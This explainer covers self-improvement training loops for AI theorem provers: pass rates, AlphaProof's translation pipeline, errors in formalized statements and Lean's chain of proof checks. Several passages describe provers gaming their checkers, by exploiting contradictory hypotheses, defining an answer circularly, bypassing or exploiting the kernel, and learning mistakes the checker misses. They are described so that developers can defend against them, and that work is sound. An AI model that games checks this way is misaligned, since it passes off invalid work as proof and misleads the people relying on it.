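# Self-improvement loops for AI in mathematics

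## How the loop works

A self-improvement loop trains an AI system on its own successful work. In mathematics, the system attempts a batch of problems, a check removes the failed attempts, and the developers train the system on the rest. The new version then attempts more problems, and the process repeats. This method is appealing because nobody has to write out the solutions. Expert-written proofs are scarce and slow to produce, but problems without solutions are easier to obtain, and a computer can often check an answer it could not have found.

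Most current systems of this kind are language models. One round goes like this:

1. Pose. The developers assemble problems, usually without solutions.
2. Attempt. The prover, meaning the model that tries to solve problems (some papers call it the solver), writes several attempts at each one.
3. Check. A checker decides which attempts to keep. It can be software that verifies a proof step by step, a comparison with a known answer, a program run, a second model that grades, or a vote among the prover's own answers.
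4. Retrain. The developers train the model on the kept attempts and go back to step 2, or to step 1 if they have fresh problems.

In the plain version of the loop, the list of problems never changes. In newer versions, a model called the conjecturer (or challenger, or proposer) also writes problems. The same network often serves as both conjecturer and prover, as in the theorem prover that Dong and Ma trained in *STP* (2025). The supply of problems then no longer runs out, and the problems can get harder as the prover improves. But the developers have to decide what makes a problem worth rewarding, and the checker is little help because it accepts any correct proof, even of a pointless theorem.

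### Lean and proof assistants

The strictest checker is a proof assistant: software that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Researchers training AI systems have used Metamath, Isabelle and, most often in recent years, Lean. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem n_plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line is a formal statement, meaning a theorem written in the proof assistant's language. The theorem is that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The word `by` opens the proof, which consists of a single tactic, `rfl`. Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes tactics as instructions for building a proof. `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides are the same once Lean unfolds the definitions. It works here because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, and the first clause of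 that definition makes n + 0 equal to n.

Lean accepts `rfl` as a proof of n + 0 = n, but not of 0 + n = n, which requires induction. The university notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* use this pair of theorems to teach induction. If a prover submits `rfl` for the second theorem, Lean returns an error and the loop discards the attempt. To give a prover an open problem, a developer writes the statement with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof.

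After the tactics build a proof, a small program called the kernel checks it. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that only the kernel has to be correct, because bugs in the tens of thousands of lines of code around it can't let a false theorem through. It also doesn't matter where a proof came from. A language model can guess wildly, and anything the kernel accepts is still a proof, even if it is far longer than any referee would read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. He joked that an attempt to write the argument in prose had run to more than 250,000 pages.

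Lean is not an AI system, as Rothgang (2026) tells newcomers in *Introduction to Mathlib*. It comes with Mathlib, a shared library that held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically. Developers commonly train a prover on Mathlib's human-written proofs before the loop begins. Rothgang also warns that readers of a verified proof still have to review the definitions. Lean's kernel certifies the statement as written, which may not be the statement its author intended.

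### Pass rate, pass@k and reward

The pass rate of a problem is the share of the prover's attempts at it that the checker accepts. It belongs to a problem and a prover together, and it moves as the prover learns. Pass@k is the share of problems that the prover solves at least once in k independent attempts. If a problem has pass rate p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

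1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and k = 8 that comes to 0.83. With p = 0.001 it comes to 0.008.

In practice p has to be estimated, and putting an estimate from a handful of attempts into this formula gives results that are too low on average. The appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contains the standard correction. If c of n attempts pass, with n at least as large as k, the corrected estimate is 1 minus the chance that k attempts drawn from those n without replacement would all be failures.

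Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they earn reward. Here the action is an attempt at a problem, and the reward is usually 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. This sounds like a different procedure from "keep the good attempts and train on them", but the two nearly coincide. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wrote out the direction in which to adjust a model so as to raise its expected reward. It is an average over attempts of

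reward × ∇ log(probability of the attempt),

where the second factor is the adjustment that makes that attempt more likely. A failed attempt has reward 0, so its term vanishes, and only the accepted attempts remain. In this simple form of the method, then, a problem on which every attempt fails has no influence on training at all.

### One round in numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 theorems. The current prover has a pass rate of 0.2 on each of 500 theorems and 0.001 on each of the other 500. It makes eight attempts at each theorem. On average, the round has these results:

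| | Pass rate 0.2 | Pass rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 500 | 500 |
| Attempts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Accepted proofs | 800 | 4 |
| Theorems solved at least once | 416 | 4 |

Half the computing went into the hard theorems and produced four proofs. The other 800 proofs, more than 99% of the new training set, are of easy theorems that the prover could already prove one time in five. If training on them raises the pass rate on the easy theorems from 0.2 to 0.5 but doesn't change the rate on the hard ones, the next round will yield about 2,000 easy proofs and, again, about four hard ones. The training set will then be larger but even more skewed toward easy theorems.

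More attempts would help, but to solve the same 83% of the hard theorems, the prover would need about 1,800 attempts at each instead of eight. It takes much less compute to change the list to theorems that the prover solves sometimes. With 500 theorems whose pass rate is 0.05 in place of the 500 hard ones, the same prover would find about 200 proofs in the same 4,000 attempts, covering 168 theorems. Theorems with a pass rate of 0.99 would be no use either, because they would fill the training set with proofs that the prover hardly needs to practice.

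(The averages also hide things. The mean pass rate over all 1,000 theorems is about 0.1, and the formula for pass@8 applied to that mean predicts 571 solved theorems. The true figure is 420. The formula holds for one problem at a time.)

If anything, the toy numbers are too optimistic. At one stage of Dong and Ma's training, the prover had solved about 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of some 89,000 formal statements. Of 2.5 million further attempts at the statements it had not yet proved, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. By contrast, the prover succeeded on at least 47% of the problems their conjecturer wrote, because they had trained the conjecturer to write problems within the prover's reach. The training signal therefore comes mainly from the conjecturer's problems, though a high success rate on them is not in itself progress on the original statements.

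The toy round pessimistically assumes that practice on easy theorems doesn't help a system prove hard ones. If that were true in general, the loop would be nearly useless. The early experiments are interesting mainly for what they found about whether such practice helps.

### Where the loop came from

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. It pairs an "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move immediately, with an "expert", a slower search that looks ahead. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert finds a better move in each, and the apprentice trains on those moves. The search uses the apprentice to decide where to look, so the expert also gets stronger, and the cycle repeats. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion. In mathematics, the term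 now covers a simpler loop, with the prover and a checker together serving as the expert. The prover samples many attempts and trains on the ones the checker accepts.

Three years later, Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, applied the idea to proofs with GPT-f, a language model that wrote proof steps for Metamath. They retrained it twice on proofs it had found. Of the two models they tested this way, the smaller improved from 34.8% to 38.3% of a held-out set of theorems, but the larger improved only from 42.6% to 43.2%. The larger model reached 47.2% only when they also trained it to predict which goals it would manage to prove and used those predictions to steer the search. It learned to make these predictions from the goals it had failed to prove as well as those it had proved, whereas plain filtering discards the failures.

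In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) then tested whether training on easy problems helps a model solve hard ones. They moved to Lean and generated 5,600 inequalities by stacking known inequalities up to six deep, giving the model proofs only for a separate set of 100 easy examples. In each round, the model searched for proofs, and the researchers retrained from the same base model on all the proofs found so far. The model eventually proved six of the 800 deepest inequalities. A control that kept sampling without retraining proved none, so training on proofs of easier inequalities had helped with the hardest ones.

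In a second, less successful test, they wrote 327 competition-style problems in Lean by hand to prepare the model for miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized contest problems. The model proved 100 of them, and they suspected that the jumps in difficulty between problems were too large for it to learn the rest. With 64 attempts per problem, the model proved 35.2% of the miniF2F test problems when the loop used only Mathlib's statements. Adding the inequalities and the handwritten problems raised this to 36.6%, about three more problems out of 244.

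STaR, from Zelikman and colleagues, ran the loop in ordinary language and used known final answers as the check. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer for training. Progress from one level to the next was clearest in addition, where the model generally did poorly on n-digit sums until it was good at sums one digit shorter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%. It then stalled with a quarter of the available problems in the training set, because the model kept failing the rest and so learned nothing from them. The researchers tried showing the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that led there. This sped up addition greatly, but on GSM8K it added only another 0.5% of the problems to the training set and raised accuracy to 10.7%. These scores are now only of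 historical interest, but the stall is still relevant. Dong and Ma cite a similar shortage, of accepted proofs, as their reason for adding a conjecturer.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

People who work on these loops often have AlphaZero in mind as a precedent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented this program, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It started with random moves and played against itself. Each finished game was scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and AlphaZero's neural network trained on those scores and on the moves its search favored. After four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, it played better chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program.

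In 2020, Polu and Sutskever compared formal mathematics to Go, since both have an automatic test of success and both seemed to allow a system to generate its own training data. Two years later, Polu and colleagues gave two reasons why self-play does not carry over directly. A Go player picks from a finite list of moves, while a proof step may require inventing a formula that appears nowhere in the problem. The larger obstacle, which they set out to address, is that proving has no opponent.

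In chess, every game begins from the same position, and the program plays against a copy of itself. The opponent is therefore always about as strong as the player, and the games get harder as fast as the player improves. Win, lose or draw, every finished game also gives the network a result to train on. Theorem proving has none of these advantages. A theorem that is too hard for the prover doesn't get easier, and the rules of Lean don't produce an easier one to try first. As a result, 3,996 of the 4,000 attempts at the hard theorems in the toy round fail.

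Polu and colleagues concluded that self-play helps mainly by supplying problems in a sensible order of difficulty, and that a varied enough collection of statements could do the same. A conjecturer can also replace the opponent, which is why Dong and Ma describe their method as self-play. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. Proving has no single starting position from which all the others follow, so AlphaProof needed a vast and varied stock of problems, but people had written many orders of magnitude fewer in Lean than were available in ordinary language.

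## Collecting problems and translating them into formal statements

A prover that works in Lean needs problems written in Lean. Mathlib supplies some, since developers can hide the proof of any theorem in the library and have the prover search for one. But Mathlib is a reference work, so its theorems are mostly building blocks for other theorems. If the prover was first trained on Mathlib, their proofs were also in its training data.

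Competition archives contain better exercises, but somebody has to translate them. miniF2F holds 488 contest problems. Hubert and colleagues had experts translate 258 past problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts. The work is slow, and experts failed to write Problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad, a combinatorics question, in Lean within a day of its release. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, run by Google DeepMind with outside contributors, that extends to research mathematics. Its 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems, make it large for a collection that people review by hand, though it is still very small for training a prover.

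Millions of problems exist in ordinary language, so most training sets now come from autoformalization, the automatic translation of such problems into formal statements. These sets include LeanWorkbook, which Dong and Ma used, and Goedel-Pset, a set of about 1.64 million statements released with the model Goedel-Prover in 2025. Researchers reuse these sets and the proofs that provers have found for them. *ProofEvolve* (2026) rechecked Goedel-Prover's proofs of LeanWorkbook statements in a fixed version of Lean and kept 20,554 of them. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a model to grade written proofs, took 98% of its material from LeanWorkbook and a similar collection, NuminaMath-LEAN.

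### AlphaProof's translation pipeline

The largest published effort is AlphaProof's. Hubert and colleagues built its dataset in four steps:

1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean, from pre-algebra to olympiad level. For about 50 of these they also wrote out the reasoning behind the translation.
2. The team showed the 50 worked examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, and had it write similar reasoning for the other translations. This produced about 7,000 training examples, each consisting of a problem, some reasoning and a formal statement.
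3. They trained a translator on these examples and had it translate problems for which they already had a reference translation. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove the new statement equivalent to the reference. If it succeeded, the translation and its reasoning went into the training set. Repeating this gave about 70,000 examples.
4. The translator turned about 1 million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. A problem of the form "find all n" gives a prover nothing to prove until someone supplies an answer, so the team collected plausible answers and inserted them.

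Step 3 is itself a self-improvement loop, modeled on STaR, with a prover as the checker. The check can accept two statements with different meanings, because Lean treats statements as equal if each implies the other, and any two true theorems imply each other. A prover that can prove both statements separately can therefore certify "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". Limiting AlphaProof's compute makes this unlikely for hard problems, but it could still happen with easy ones.

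The references can also be wrong, so that a correct translation fails the comparison. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found a wrong reference for the textbook exercise of proving that 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/n is never an integer. In the reference, every term of the sum is 1/(n+2), so the total is n/(n+2), which is obviously not an integer because it lies between 0 and 1.

Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, about three Lean experts graded AlphaProof's translator on one translation of each of 50 olympiad problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It translated 60% of the olympiad problems and 64% of the Putnam problems correctly. Olympiad accuracy varied widely by subject, with 13 of 16 correct in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory and 7 of 21 in combinatorics. These scores are for translations that had already been filtered through a vote among candidates, a syntax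 check, a back-translation check and quick attempts at proof and disproof.

Translating each problem many times makes a correct translation more likely. If each attempt at a combinatorics problem had an independent one-in-three chance of being right, ten attempts would include a right one 98% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, though, because a model that gets a definition wrong once will probably get it wrong again. The translation also took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 80,000 for the main training loop that used the results.

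### What a wrong translation does to training

At those accuracy rates, tens of millions of AlphaProof's 80 million statements may not have matched the original problems. Hubert and colleagues argue that this matters little, because AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem. AlphaProof randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove each statement. Lean checks both kinds of proof and the network trains on both.

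*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example that fits this argument. The original problem is to find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, and the answer is t = 2. The translation makes t a natural number. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. At t = 2, 4 − 24 therefore comes out as 0 and the total as 180. This makes the formal statement false, but disproving it is a reasonable exercise in arithmetic. The system never selects a statement again once AlphaProof has disproved it, and it gives low priority to statements that AlphaProof proves every time, so a bad translation uses up only a few attempts.

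The argument works less well for statements with no mathematics left in them. An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, contained one that Ammanamanchi and colleagues work through. The original comes from the 2011 IMO shortlist. It concerns an infinite word W, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. The task is to prove that W contains at least n finite words of a certain kind. (The kind doesn't matter here.) To express "minimal period", the translation uses two hypotheses:

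```lean
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

Under the first hypothesis, shifting W by N places leaves it unchanged. Under the second, no smaller shift N' does. That looks right until N' is 0:

1. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, so 0 is one of the values below N.
2. By the second hypothesis, shifting W by 0 places must change it.
3. But shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, and `rfl` is enough to prove this.
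4. The hypotheses contradict each other, and from a contradiction any conclusion follows.

A model wrote this proof, and it is valid, but it would also work if the conclusion were 1 = 2. Requiring N' to be greater than 0 fixes this.

In a training loop, this proof earns the same reward as a real solution. A prover that meets enough such statements may learn to search the hypotheses for translation errors before it tries any mathematics, which is useless on correctly translated problems. AlphaProof sets mastered statements aside, which limits how often the prover can collect this reward, but a loop that samples its problems uniformly has no such limit. The proof does more harm outside training if someone reports it as a solution to the shortlist problem.

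### How common the errors are

Human translators make these mistakes too. People wrote the miniF2F statements by hand and used them for years to compare provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports errors in about 40% of them. In most of the problems, the Lean version was simpler than the original.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal statements of 50 theorems from a leading research journal. Even after the team had reviewed these by hand, audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed all of these errors before release, and nobody has found another since.

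*Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected errors by cause. Nearly half misrepresent the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or misplacing a quantifier. Another 35% come from features of Lean such as natural-number subtraction, and only 16 errors come from mistakes in the source. (The *Annals* team counts 511 merged corrections in the same repository by October 2026, so the two counts probably measure different things.) An audit of 100 of the collection's statements, none of them open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning without getting easier, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than the original. At least in this sample, a bad translation was more likely to waste a prover's effort than to make the problem easier.

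Some errors in formal statements can be detected without understanding the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such errors and ran them over 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements including many duplicates. The programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 of them to be real defects. More than half of the proven defects were in one benchmark, ProverBench, nearly all because its files assumed facts as axioms. The count of 398 is a minimum, since the programs can't detect when a well-formed statement means something different from the original problem.

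They also corrected 20 unprovable statements whose defects had been proven. Two provers had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

### Proofs that settled something else

A faithful translation isn't enough when the written problem differs from what its author meant. Erdős Problem 728 is about whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!. As written, a and b each had to exceed εn for a given ε, and a+b had to exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. If ε is below 1, a = b = n works for every sufficiently large n, because both products are n!·n!. The source left out an upper limit on a+b, which *Formal Conjectures* has since added.

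There are two accounts of what went wrong with Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the AI system Aristotle proved a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and that nobody had noticed the mismatch until then. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports a failure on a larger scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized. Jack McCarthy went through that book and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

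The paper's title refers to a different kind of mismatch. In 2026 OpenAI published written and Lean proofs that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two proofs and found that some intermediate steps differ. One written lemma bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. For a bound involving pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different argument. The researchers conclude that the Lean proof can't be used to verify the written one, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

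OpenAI's Lean theorem is the statement already published in the *Formal Conjectures* repository, with changes only to things like imports and notation, so OpenAI did not prove the wrong theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem.

They reproduced the effect on a small scale by giving GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. This doesn't harm a loop that rewards proofs of formal statements, but the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument and to a developer who trains a model on pairs of written and formal proofs.

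### Filters and how much they miss

The filter that needs the least computation checks whether Lean can parse the statement. It removes malformed output, but a translator pushed to produce acceptable output can pass it with an empty statement. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns, including "there exists an x such that True". GPT-5 produced 54 statements of this general type, and a Goedel model produced 66.

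A quick attempt at disproof catches many false statements. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof had to sift through hundreds of guessed answers to each "find all" problem. With at most ten minutes of search per guess, it disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest of the competition. The filter works well where the prover is already strong, but a statement that the prover fails to disprove may still be false.

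Disproof can't catch statements that are true for a trivial reason. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a vacuity check for these, which replaces the conclusion in a finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The CombiBench proof above would fail this check.

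In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language and a reviewer compares the result with the original. The vacuity check was added after the back-translation of a formula from an online reference work on mathematical functions passed as faithful, although two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. Such a contradiction is easy to miss because "no smaller number is a period" also reads naturally in English. Bastounis and colleagues add that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful. It is unclear how often the method fails when used alone.

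Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested model review on 92 problems with known labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from 2025, caught 87% and 91% of the errors, but only 30% and 24% of the errors they reported were real. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses a two-stage review, with Claude Opus 5.5 running the first stage, and estimates that this review misses about one in six of the errors that people confirm. The human reviewers also made mistakes, accepting by majority vote at least three translations that can be shown in Lean to be unfaithful.

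As a rough illustration, suppose 40 of 100 translations are wrong, as with AlphaProof's olympiad problems. A review that misses one error in six lets about seven wrong ones through. Even if it rejects none of the 60 good translations, about 10% of what remains is wrong. That is probably tolerable for training. False alarms are tolerable there too, because a developer with dozens of versions of each problem can discard some good ones. For a benchmark of 100 problems, however, a person has to look into every alarm.

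No filter can be perfect. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every case whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation, because a definition may refer to an object that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, and then uses n in a routine calculation. If there is no such n, the calculation is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean still accepts the translation. The theorem is about the worst case, so it implies little about error rates on contest problems.

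### Setting problems aside

Developers also need held-out problems, which they keep out of training and use only to measure ability. They should choose these before translation. AlphaProof's dataset had about 80 formal versions of each problem on average, so randomly splitting the formal statements would have put versions of the same problem in both the training and held-out sets.

Hubert and colleagues split the problems by source, reserving 189 Putnam problems, all from even-numbered years since 1990, and using others for training. They filtered the translation pipeline to remove every document that looked too similar to a benchmark problem, and they kept Lean code out of the network's initial training text. That text may still have been contaminated with ordinary-language solutions to old olympiad problems. The 2024 olympiad was a cleaner test, because the team stopped the main training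 and fixed all settings before the problems were published.

Held-out problems can also leak into training data after the test. Wieser (2025) explained online, in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, that the AlphaProof team had released its Putnam proofs only as a PDF because one of the benchmark's creators worried that plain text would end up in other models' training data.

A held-out set needs more careful checking than a training set. One false statement among 80 million training problems wastes a few attempts, but the four unprovable statements in the *Formal Conjectures* sample of 100 limit every prover's score to 96%. The AlphaProof team corrected miniF2F before testing on it, which makes their result hard to compare with scores on other versions. To keep scores comparable, *Formal Conjectures* freezes its test sets and labels each release with a version of the problems and a version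 of Lean. Corrections go only into the next version of the problems, so they don't change what an old score measures.

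## Checking proofs and answers

A checker can go wrong in two ways. If it rejects a correct attempt, the loop wastes some computing. If it accepts a wrong one, the prover trains on a mistake. The common checkers need different things to work with, and they let different mistakes through:

| Checker | What it needs | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, with an axiom check | A formal statement | Proofs of a mistranslated statement; rarely, proofs that exploit a software fault |
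| Running a program | Something a program can test | Failures in cases the program doesn't test |
| Matching a known final answer | The answer | Right answers from guesses or bad reasoning |
| A model that grades written proofs | Preferably a reference solution | Convincing proofs with gaps |

### What an imperfect checker keeps

Suppose a prover makes N attempts at problems of about equal difficulty, and a share p of the attempts are correct. The checker accepts a share t of the correct ones, which puts Npt correct attempts into the training set. It also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, which adds N(1 − p)f mistakes. The share of kept attempts that are correct is therefore

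pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Take a checker that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it keeps:

| Share of attempts that are correct (p) | Correct attempts kept | Wrong attempts kept | Share of kept attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, but there are far more wrong attempts on hard problems for it to let through. The check multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong attempts by t/f = 19, so 1:1 becomes 19:1 and 1:99 becomes 19:99. For 95% of accepted attempts to be correct in the last row, the checker could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong attempts.

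This is a problem for a self-improvement loop, which most needs the rare successes on hard problems. An imperfect checker also distorts the pass rate, which counts accepted attempts rather than correct ones. If the prover can't solve a problem, this checker still gives it a pass rate of 5%. A developer looking for problems that the prover solves occasionally would then choose that problem for training, and every accepted solution would be wrong.

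The value of f also changes during training. Training makes accepted attempts more likely, including the wrong ones, so the prover may learn to make the kind of mistake that its checker misses.

### Lean's chain of checks

With Lean, f is close to zero, provided the developer does more than check that the file compiles. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain bugs, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, which makes sense even if the prover has no intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning favors whatever earns the reward.

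The basic check is the kernel's. When the kernel accepts a proof, two blue ticks appear beside the theorem in the editor. But the ticks cover only the theorem they stand next to, as this example shows:

```lean
theorem shortcut (n : Nat) : n + 1 = n := by
  sorry

theorem one_is_zero : (1 : Nat) = 0 := by
  exact shortcut 0
```

The second theorem gets ticks because its proof follows correctly from the first. The first has only the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, so Lean assumes the statement using a special axiom, `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms one_is_zero` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and here the list would include `sorryAx`.

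A sound proof should depend on at most three axioms, all standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal. (This is the rule that complicated AlphaProof's comparison of translations.)
- `Quot.sound`: if two objects are related, the classes they belong to are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any type that has one.

Any other axiom on the list is an extra assumption. Some tactics run compiled code to finish a calculation and add an axiom that asserts the result. These proofs may be correct, but external checkers can't confirm them because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A developer who wants the strictest checks has to forbid these tactics.

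The axiom list is not enough to catch a program that bypasses the kernel. Tactics are programs that can use low-level commands to add a theorem to Lean's records without any check. The tool lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel.

For high-risk cases, The Lean Language Reference recommends a further tool, Comparator. The developer writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, and the prover submits its proof in a separate "solution" file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof, and checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the challenge file. It then replays the proof through the official kernel and, optionally, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, permits the same three axioms.

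Comparing the two statements matters because a prover that can edit a problem can make it trivial. *h1* (2026), a paper on a proving system that works with general-purpose language models, describes how this can happen when a problem asks for an answer. Suppose the task is to define a number called `answer` and prove that it equals the smallest number with some property. A prover could define `answer` as "the smallest number with this property". Both sides of the equation are then the same by definition, so `rfl` proves the theorem. The kernel accepts the proof because it is valid, but the proof doesn't show what the number is. The *h1* team doesn't count such outputs as solutions.

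Provers have sometimes gained acceptance by exploiting software faults instead of proving the theorem. As a remedy, Lean's creator recommends rechecking proofs with up-to-date, independently written kernels in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). This has become much easier since October 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes a single command, `lake check`, that exports a development and rechecks it in a sandbox, and a stricter mode that also runs four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so a final recheck need not add much time to a training loop.

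Even then, accepting a proof means trusting that the sandbox holds, that the kernels do not all share a fault, and that the statement in the challenge file means what its author intended. The statement is the most likely of these to be wrong, given the error rates in translated problems.

### Programs and final answers

Many problems can be solved by finding an object that a program can test. For example, a program can check a claimed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, however they were found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes two collections of open problems of this kind, HorizonMath (101 problems) and FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 problems). The collections include optimization problems and searches for objects that may not exist. But the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, and a program can't test infinitely many cases one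 at a time.

The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 the second collection lost two problems because their programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. A low t like this can make a solvable problem look impossible.

When the attempt is a program, developers usually run it on test inputs. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, a study of self-play for writing code, calls rewards from such tests brittle and prone to spreading errors. It replaces them with formal verification, which covers every input that the specification allows. Its model had up to 9.6 times the pass@1 of the baselines, and the researchers found formal verification essential to the result. Testing on finitely many inputs has the same weakness in mathematics as in code.

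Final-answer matching takes little compute and needs no formal language. If the answer key is right, it almost never misgrades an answer. But a training loop keeps the whole solution, including reasoning that the matching didn't check. Suppose a model has to find the largest C such that a² + b² ≥ C·ab for all positive a and b. It can try a = b = 1, get C = 2, and stop. The answer is correct, since (a − b)² is never negative, but the model has tested only one case and hasn't proved that the inequality holds for the others. The same shortcut gives C = 3 for a² + 2b² ≥ C·ab, where the right answer is 2√2, or about 2.83. A loop that rewards the first solution makes this kind of mistake more likely.

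Language models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), an average of 59.7% of solutions across models wrongly generalized from easy cases and 85.0% had gaps in the logic, while only 6.8% had miscalculations. Larger models got more final answers right, but the share of solutions with both a right answer and valid steps did not rise in the same way. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad solutions in which models reached the right answer by guessing or by invalid manipulations. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), models with a code tool got more answers right but reasoned worse on average.

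*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarizes an early study of 455 problems from IMO shortlists, in which people read the AI solutions that ended in the right answer. Only 14.3% of o3-mini's solutions and 12.5% of o1's were fully correct, and none of those by DeepSeek R1, o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 were. A training set of these models' solutions, selected by final answer, would have consisted mostly of flawed proofs.

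Those models are now old, and newer ones write far better proofs. Rewarding final answers also worked very well for a time, taking language models from poor scores to near the maximum in about a year on answer-only contests such as the AIME, an American high-school competition. So a loop can evidently learn a lot from solutions with gaps. It is much less clear that it can learn to write proofs this way, and problems that ask only for a proof have no final answer to match.

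### DeepSeekMath-V2

Another way to check a proof is to have a model read it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to grade proofs, then used its grades to reward a model that writes proofs. Both models work in ordinary language, and the grading model sees no reference solution.

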